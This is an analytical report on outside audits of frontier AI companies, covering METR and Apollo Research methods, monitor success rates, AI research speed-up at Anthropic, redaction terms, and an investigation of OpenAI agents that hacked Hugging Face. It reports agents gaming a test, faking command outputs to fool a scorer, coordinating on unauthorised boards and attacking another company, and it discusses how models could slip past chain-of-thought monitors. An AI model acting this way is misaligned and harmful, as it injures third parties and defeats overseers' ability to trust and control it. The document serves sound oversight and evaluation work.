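METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them. For many claims, it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates helped support the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable.

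A dishonest company could confirm a false assumption on the checklist, supply only samples in which nothing went wrong, and withhold the most troubling documents. METR tried to guard against this by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time METR published the review, it had interviewed one person and found no sign of a substantial inconsistency in that interview.

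One interview is unlikely to expose a false answer. If, among employees with relevant knowledge, one in ten knew that an answer was false and would say so, one interview with a randomly chosen employee from this group would expose it 10% of the time, and ten interviews would expose it 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Volunteers are not a random sample, and people involved in a deception are unlikely to volunteer. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. This answer, too, came from Anthropic itself, which said that it had received no reports of its safety policy being broken in connection with sabotage.

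These precautions make lying harder because more people have to keep quiet, but they can't replace direct access to records. A review like METR's shows whether the company's conclusion follows from the facts as the company describes them.

### Apollo Research's four claims

A company that writes its own safety argument can leave out the claims it would find hardest to defend. Apollo Research proposes to prevent this by setting the claims in advance and having embedded evaluators try to verify or refute them. It calls its principles of 30 September a minimal starting point and took many of them from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. It warns that the evaluators' work may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions about development.

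A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applied the approach to a narrow form of scheming it calls subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Apollo Research argues that developers can continue safely only if they can confidently make four claims. One of these claims, about tests, refers to red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

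| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | What a clean result could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task on which runs that got round a control scored higher than runs that respected it | Tasks that the evaluator never examined |
| Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no inclination towards subversion | A realistic test in which the model switches off oversight without anyone telling it to | A model that recognised the tests and behaved well |
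| Models never attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt, whether or not it succeeded | Attempts that left no trace in the records |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | A model that gets round a control while the monitors notice nothing | Ways of hiding that nobody has thought to test |

In July, Apollo Research listed what an assessment of a training run could examine, including intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and their rewards, records of the model's attempts, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The developer's response matters because penalising only the cheating it can see may teach the model to cheat less visibly. METR had raised this possibility about Opus 4, because Anthropic had trained the model not to repeat the cheating the company caught.

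An evaluator can undermine the claim about tests without seeing the model misbehave, by showing that the model can easily tell the tests from real use. Such tests are not strong, so the model's good behaviour in them doesn't support the claim.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. METR found that monitors that could read an agent's reasoning had an average success rate of 80%. At that rate, the chance that they would miss three subversion attempts in a row is under 1% (0.2³). At the 52% rate for monitors that could not read the reasoning, it is 11% (0.48³). Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. A model that has found a reliable way past the monitors could evade them every time, so a lack of alerts would be weak evidence that it had not attempted subversion.

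METR's objection to Anthropic's argument in 2025 applies here too. If a model can undermine a control without writing down any reasoning about it, monitors that read the chain of thought will miss it. An evaluator could test for this by training a model to subvert a control secretly and seeing whether the monitors catch it. METR similarly recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models deliberately made to misbehave.

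Narrower claims are easier to refute. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six for monitoring, including that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that they can be trusted. Monitors may not be trustworthy because developers often build them from their own models, which might share the faults they are supposed to catch. A single unmonitored internal system would refute the claim about coverage. METR found a gap of roughly this kind in its March test at Anthropic.

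The four claims also need sharper definitions, and Cotra doubts that developers' claims about loss of control are precise enough to verify yet. An agent that hacks another company to finish its task is dangerous but has not necessarily subverted its own developer's controls. The OpenAI agents that used a German wiki to swap tips for evading restrictions look more like a counterexample, if those restrictions count as control mechanisms and the episode counts as internal use. Before testing starts, the evaluator and the company should write down which models and dates a claim covers and what would count as an attempt.

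### The claims in the pilot at OpenAI

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI has two stages, and Apollo plans two public reports. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, one will cover training incentives, and the other will cover tests, internal use and detection. Each will set out the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

An evaluator could use the access OpenAI has offered to check the claim about training. They could begin by searching the training data for tasks in which a model could get around a control, then compare the scores of runs in which it did with those of runs in which it didn't. If the runs with subversion scored higher, tests on checkpoints from before and after that part of training could show whether the model had become more inclined to subvert controls. Researchers at OpenAI could explain whether anyone had noticed and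 what they changed.

The evaluator could check the claim about tests by rerunning OpenAI's tests and adding more realistic ones. It would need to sample unflagged activity to check the claim about internal use. It could check the claim about detection by slipping known examples of subversion into the monitored activity and counting how many the monitors catch.

The pilot may not allow all this. On 4 December EconoTimes reported a complaint from Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, that in OpenAI's view the work extended only to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

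Even under these terms, the evaluators could refute the claim about training with one well-documented counterexample. If they found nothing, they could say only that the part of training they examined did not seem to reward subversion. The public reports should state this narrower claim, or readers may take a clean result as a finding about OpenAI's models in general. Apollo Research considers its right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement.

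### Comparing the two approaches

METR's reviews and Apollo Research's claims partly overlap. Anthropic's 2025 claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks resembles Apollo Research's claim about detection, and Anthropic's claim about dangerous goals resembles Apollo Research's claim about tests. But Apollo Research's list has no equivalent to Anthropic's claim that the model was too unreliable to carry out a complex plan. Unreliability was a reasonable defence of Opus 4, and METR relied on it when other parts of the argument looked weak. This defence becomes less convincing as models get better at long tasks, so developers will increasingly need the kinds of evidence that Apollo Research asks for.

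None of Anthropic's three general claims was about what training had rewarded. METR had to raise this through its checklist, and the first answer turned out to be wrong. With a fixed list, reviewers would ask every company this question, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves, and the results would be easier to compare between companies.

Reviewing the company's argument is a better way to judge how large a risk is than checking Apollo Research's four claims. METR could weigh nine routes to catastrophe, the model's limited abilities and the company's safeguards together, and conclude that the risk was low even though some claims were doubtful. Apollo Research's claims are closer to being simply true or false. One clumsy attempt to switch off a monitor would refute the claim about internal use, but it would not show that a catastrophe was likely. The four claims also leave out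 misuse, theft of the model and dangerous mistakes by a model that isn't trying to subvert anyone.

A small team can do a useful review in weeks if the company cooperates and shares an unredacted report, while checking the four claims properly would require examining training, tests and internal use from inside the company. Anyone commissioning an audit could start by requiring the company to include the four claims in its risk report, with its evidence for each. A reviewer could then look for gaps in the argument, and embedded evaluators could spend their limited time on the claims that the company's conclusion depends on most.

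## Combining evidence to judge a whole company or an incident

A reviewer who works from a company's risk report starts with evidence the company selected. To judge a whole company or reconstruct an incident, evaluators have to gather several kinds of evidence themselves and decide how much weight to give each piece. METR did this three times in 2026, when it assessed four companies at once, investigated the hack of Hugging Face, and examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Each time, at least one source would have misled anyone who relied on it alone.

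### Four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*

METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes the plan behind the *Frontier Risk Report*, which was to assess regularly whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control. METR would assess each company separately and then combine the results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

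Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

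Other terms favoured the companies. A company could leave the pilot silently until it approved the use of its information, so the public would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left after reading an unflattering private report. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main question. The public report is therefore better evidence about AI agents at leading companies in general than about which company was the most careful.

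METR organised the evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity. The table draws on METR's *Progress Report March* (2026).

| Question | Main evidence | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harm could agents do? | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own; eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight; companies' accounts of how they used agents | Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. |
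| Motive: would they try? | Incidents from system cards, incidents that companies reported privately, and cheating in METR's own tests; the incentives that training created | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the job or appear to. METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Details of the models' design; tests without written reasoning; companies' statements about training and monitoring | Models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so reading it was likely to reveal a plot. Companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail. |

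To judge motive, METR relied more on incidents than on tests of inclination or staged demonstrations of misalignment, which it gave little weight. It rated incidents on one scale for how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and on another for what the agent had done to hide this. Incidents from real work are less affected by evaluation awareness, but companies can report only the incidents they notice, so well-hidden ones are probably underrepresented.

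METR also treated the absence of some evidence as informative. For instance, if agents could easily seize resources for themselves, somebody might have caught one doing it. The strength of this argument depends on how likely people were to notice and report such an event, so the gaps in monitoring weaken it.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This reassurance depends mostly on the agents' limited means. They already misbehaved to complete tasks, and monitors already had weaknesses, but the agents weren't skilled enough to exploit those weaknesses on a large scale. Their skill improves with each new model, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially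 more plausible within months.

The conclusion can be criticized because METR put no probability on "plausibly". One reader may take the word to mean 5% and another 50%, and they would want very different precautions. Readers who work out their own figure can also end up far apart. Someone who gives means, motive and opportunity a 30% chance each, and treats them as independent, gets a 3% chance of all three (0.3³), while someone who gives each 70% gets 34% (0.7³). The three are probably not independent, since a model that is better at hacking may also be better at avoiding monitors.

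METR had no record of past rogue deployments to calculate a probability from, and an exact figure would have suggested more knowledge than METR had. A rough range would still have been useful. If METR's next report again finds small rogue deployments "plausible", readers won't be able to tell whether the risk has doubled or stayed the same.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In the July hack of Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for days without permission, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know they were attacking another company. The hack was still not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

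OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, which, according to OpenAI (2026), helped check what the agents had done on OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and that almost all the data came from 7 July or later. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and some had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both matters were out of scope.

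On 29 July the parties agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test the agents were taking had contributed. METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post, and OpenAI added the last. The agreement left out the questions that matter most for judging whether the incident could happen again: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

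#### Records and methods

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen this way consists mostly of attackers, so it can't show what share of the agents joined the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that a simple search had linked to the main message board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. They also had about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files.

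The investigators used the board to check how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators could see only a bit over 90% of what the agents did there. Other investigators can easily use the same check whenever two systems have recorded the same events.

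Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. OpenAI provided the computing for this, worth roughly $400,000, for free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators spot-checked as far as they could.

These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers; the other attackers ran on an internal research model. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also said they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI. Using another developer's model would at least have removed the worry about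 Sol judging copies of itself, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential records.

#### What the investigators found

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages as folder names in an internal store of software packages. One agent started the main message board late on 8 July.

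Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They then spent days looking for ways to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores immediately by submitting the flags.

Some of them looked to Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face account passwords online and posted them. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own programs there. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join in.

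The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, though people had previously believed that only one or two did.

The transcripts also gave evidence of why the agents joined the attack. The analysis agents classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. They counted 97 seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 seeking solutions or other agents' work, and 21 aiming to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none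 did.

#### Faked records and open questions

A transcript normally shows which commands an agent ran and what they returned. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained entries that agents had faked. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were developing these tricks to deceive the scorer they imagined, and they discussed them openly in their reasoning and on the board. Someone who had only the list of commands could have mistaken a fake result for a real one.

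All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

They also could not establish why a large share of the agents, including the leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspected an outside process had ended the runs. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so its end is weak evidence of how well either company could have stopped it at full strength.

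The most important unresolved question is whether training contributed to the agents' behavior. A researcher told the investigators that agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate with one another, which could explain why they followed instructions from strangers on a message board. The investigators could not pursue this because it was out of scope. A company that limits an investigation to what happened should expect investigators to find evidence of why it happened, and the agreement should let them follow up on it.

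OpenAI published its own account on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its account, so agreement between the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR had far more time for its assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is about 27 person-weeks, compared with at most 18 person-days on site for the three Hugging Face investigators.

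*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees and read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. It did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

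#### Measuring the pace

METR first had to establish whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could include models that were never released to the public because it dated each model by when most employees got access to it. An outsider who knows only the public release dates can't include those models.

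| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

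The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumed distribution of test-task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An auditor who reported only the main result and its interval would have ruled out 1.1 and 1.4 without good reason.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later improvement look larger than it was.

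#### Finding the cause

A benchmark index can show that progress has sped up, but not why. METR used the compute records to confidently rule out one explanation: that Anthropic had started increasing its training compute faster. It relied heavily on judgement to assess the other explanations. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, and thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

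Interviews helped explain how AI could have this effect, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on what caused the speed-up. One researcher said that colleagues used to leave some experiments untried because coding an idea could take two days, and that with AI they now tested far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company's models would not improve 12 times faster, because a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

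Anthropic's public and private documents also gave different impressions. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two.

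#### Disagreement among the assessors

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The evidence was ambiguous enough that careful people could weigh it differently, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to decide whether they would have agreed with the majority.

METR's staff had already disagreed about a related question in July. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line was as good as before, standard economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. The amount of code may overstate the gain, because agents may write longer programs than people do and a researcher's job includes much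 more than programming.

Whoever commissions an assessment like this could ask each assessor to write down an estimate before the team discusses the question, then publish the spread of estimates. A team that reports only its majority view can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Assessors who hear the most senior person's estimate first may also adjust their own towards it.

#### What the conclusion covers

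METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and easily graded answers. AP (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR was uncertain how far the benchmark results carry over to open-ended work, and Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming saturated.

The assessment also had a gap that METR had not planned. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so readers can't use the assessment to confirm that split.

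In December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people, less than a year away. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, and a trend measured while people still direct the research is an unreliable guide to what will happen when they stop.

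### What each kind of evidence could and could not show

Tests and incidents supported most of the *Frontier Risk Report*'s conclusion, and internal records supported most of the Hugging Face findings. The assessment of Anthropic combined the company's own scores with METR's judgement. The table shows what each kind of evidence added and how it could have misled someone who relied on it alone.

| Evidence | What it added | How it could mislead alone |
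|---|---|---|
| Tests of models | Agents were weak at stealth and strategy, which limited the danger in early 2026 | Tests of single agents can miss what hundreds can do together |
| Company documents | Anthropic's private estimate was very close to a doubling | The public version left a different impression |
| Questionnaires and polls | Companies stated that they had not deliberately trained reasoning to look legible | A poll suggested a 12-fold gain in personal speed, while model progress roughly doubled |
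| Interviews | Staff explained how AI changed which experiments they tried | Employees disagreed about the main cause |
| Internal records | Transcripts and messages showed how many agents attacked and why | Some transcripts contained faked commands, and none showed how training had produced the behaviour |

A company that relied only on single-agent scores to set its safeguards could set them too low. METR measures its time horizon in separate runs, with each agent working alone. On the message board, however, some agents gathered information for the others at the risk of ruining their own chances, and one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

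Auditors can also correct a test score by reading the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR's AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Without that review, METR could have counted some of those runs as legitimate successes.

A controlled experiment would be the best way to find out how much AI speeds people up, because it compares similar work done with and without AI. METR tried one with software developers but judged the results unreliable in February (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI may be the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understated the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents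 at once. An AI company could still run such an experiment on its own staff, but it would have to make some of them work without AI.

### Combining sources that are not independent

Several pieces of evidence can justify much more confidence than one, but only if they could be wrong for different reasons. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's monitoring has a serious gap, and then an employee describes one. If such a report is three times as likely when the gap exists as when it doesn't, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. A second, equally strong and independent piece of evidence would raise the probability to 69%. If the second source is a document that only repeats the same employee's account, the probability should stay at 43%.

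Auditors can't easily get independent pieces of evidence, because most of the evidence comes from the company. In the Anthropic assessment, for example, an employee's view of how fast the models were improving may have been based on the same benchmark scores that METR was analysing. Interviewers can ask people what their opinions are based on, and give less weight to those based on data the auditor already has.

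Whether two sources are independent also depends on the kind of error. Wijk and colleagues could use the message board to find gaps in the transcripts because a technical fault in one was unlikely to affect the other in the same way. But OpenAI supplied both, so comparing them offers much less protection against a company that deliberately removes the same events from each. To guard against that, investigators would need records the company doesn't control. In this incident, the obvious source was Hugging Face, whose servers the agents had attacked.

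## Publishing the findings: redactions and protection from retaliation

An evaluator can weigh its evidence well and still publish a report that nobody else can check. Most of the evidence belongs to the company, which usually has some say over how much of it the public sees. It is best to settle how much say the company has before anyone knows the findings.

### The terms, point by point

A company has the most control if it can veto a report. Anthropic could veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But readers can't tell how many other reviews a company with a veto has stopped. Suppose reviewers write ten favourable reviews and ten unfavourable ones, and the company vetoes half of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees twice as many favourable reviews as unfavourable ones, even if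 every reviewer was honest.

When Anthropic announced the placement of METR's embedded team in October, it gave up the veto but kept a right to require narrow redactions. METR's November assessment had begun in August, before that announcement, and its terms let Anthropic redact more. The table compares those terms with Apollo Research's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, of its agreement with OpenAI.

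| Point | Anthropic and METR (November assessment) | OpenAI and Apollo Research (pilot) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may redact? | Anthropic, though METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions | OpenAI may request redactions |
| On what grounds? | The information is not public | The information is confidential, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion. An unfavourable finding is not enough of a reason. |
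| What about delays? | METR published a week after the work ended | OpenAI can request a delay |
| May the evaluator say that something is missing? | Yes, and also whether a finding depended significantly on it | Yes, and also how it affects the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| How may the evaluator use employees' statements? | METR reported some researchers' views without naming them; Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently |

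OpenAI's grounds for redaction are narrower on paper, but nearly all the evidence in an embedded evaluation is confidential, so a company that dislikes a finding will almost always have a permitted reason to redact the evidence for it. Readers can't see the company's motive, but they can sometimes check whether it applies the same standard to favorable and unfavorable results. If a report includes one monitor's success rate and omits another's, the evaluator should explain why the omitted rate was more sensitive.

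Delaying publication can be reasonable if a report describes a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed, but it can also make a warning useless. OpenAI released models so often in 2026 that, with a two-month delay, a report on the newest model could appear after its successor. An agreement can limit this harm by setting a maximum delay and letting the evaluator announce that a finished report exists.

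### OpenAI's attestation rule

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells Apollo Research that the monitors were off for two days during a training run. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds, or it can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement vouching that the gap occurred. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

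There are good reasons for such a rule. Engineers misremember things and repeat rumours, so a dated record deserves more trust than a casual remark. An attestation also makes the company responsible for the statement, so it can't later blame a misinformed employee.

The rule works worst for facts that leave no record, such as a manager dismissing a warning in a meeting. Evaluators talk to staff largely to learn about such facts. If OpenAI won't attest to what happened in the meeting, the public may never hear about it, even if several employees describe it the same way.

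A refusal is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI would have to decline if the engineer was wrong and might prefer to decline even if the engineer was right. Readers would learn more if the company had to say whether it considered the statement false, couldn't confirm it, or wanted to keep it confidential.

A request for an attestation may also expose the person who spoke. If Apollo talks to three people about monitoring and then asks OpenAI to confirm a two-day gap, OpenAI can probably guess who mentioned it. An evaluator can make this harder by asking the company to attest to a long list of standard facts before the interviews begin, much as METR does with its assurance checklist. The list could include a question about all interruptions in monitoring, so that no question would point to the engineer.

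### What Anthropic removed from the November report

METR could freely publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it couldn't publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. It responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

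Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

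A reader's trust in the evaluator therefore matters a lot. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, which would make its conclusion right, and that if METR misinterpreted it, there is still a 50% chance that the conclusion is right. That reader should be 90% confident in the conclusion (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). A reader who puts the chance of a correct interpretation at only 40% should be 70% confident (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). If METR could publish the evidence, the two readers could examine it and might come to agree. While it stays hidden, they can mostly argue about METR, so METR's social ties to Anthropic matter more than they would if the evidence were public.

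Anthropic's reason is plausible, since any competitor could use a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and either motive would lead to the same redactions.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White replied for the company on 4 December, refusing to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

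Anthropic's reason is a better argument for withholding the evidence from the public than for withholding it from everyone except METR. A second evaluator could read the full report at Anthropic's offices and say publicly whether it agreed, with little risk of helping a rival. A company could also agree to release most of the redacted evidence after, say, a year, since research methods lose some of their commercial value as competitors develop their own.

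The evaluator can also judge the redactions, since it has seen what the company removed. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR found the redactions justified on balance. For the February 2026 risk report, which relied substantially on non-public evidence, METR stated that it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. An agreement could require the evaluator to give an opinion every time, at least on the redactions that affect its conclusions.

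Redaction affects some reports much less. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, no redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. This statement is more useful to readers than a count of redactions, because removing one crucial detail can matter more than removing fifty trivial ones.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

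A company can also give the public a misleading impression without redacting anything, by wording its public and private reports differently. In the public version of its August risk report, for example, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the claim. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in it and preferred the wording "roughly two".

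The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess. But many readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company was fairly sure it was still some way below a factor of 2, when it had told its private readers that it might already have passed it.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses progress at twice the rate before AI assistance as a marker of danger, and METR thought the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

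Commercial secrecy doesn't easily explain the wording, because a competitor would learn no more about Anthropic's methods from "roughly two" than from "not yet 2". The public waited twelve weeks for the clarification, and got it only because an outsider had seen both versions and was free to compare them.

Any evaluator with access to a private report can easily compare it with the public version. The evaluator can mark each place where the public version sounds more certain or reassuring, and ask the company to change or explain the wording. If the company refuses, the evaluator can publish its own description of the difference, as METR did.

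### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra sees three benefits in outside investigators publishing as much of their evidence as they can.

First, publishing lets companies learn from one another. Competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing detailed information privately, and attempts to set up private exchanges have struggled. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read their rivals' papers and system cards to see how those companies handle practical problems such as monitoring. These documents usually lack the detail the researchers would need to copy a method and test whether it works for them.

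Published evidence also lets outside scientists help set safety standards. At present they know too little about what happens inside the companies to contribute much. They would bring fresh ideas and different incentives, since a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less than company employees do from faster progress. Cotra expects standards written with their help to strike a very different balance between safety and speed.

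The third benefit is that outsiders can evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't easily tell whether its investigation was thorough or friendly to the company. Requiring evaluators to explain their evidence and methods makes weak work harder to hide, and companies gain less by choosing a lenient evaluator.

Cotra doesn't expect complete openness, because evaluators have limited time and companies will want to protect trade secrets. The report on the Hugging Face hack described its methods in an appendix but did not include the investigators' prompts or code. Readers still have to trust that the evaluators aren't lying, but Cotra doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions as well. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as its authors can.

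The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the November redactions, which was concern that rivals would learn from the published evidence. However, the knowledge Cotra wants rivals to gain is mostly different from the knowledge Anthropic wants to protect. Almost everyone benefits if a competitor learns how to build a better monitor, while learning how to run twice as many experiments a week may only speed up its work. A company therefore has a much weaker case for redacting evidence about its safeguards than evidence about its research methods.

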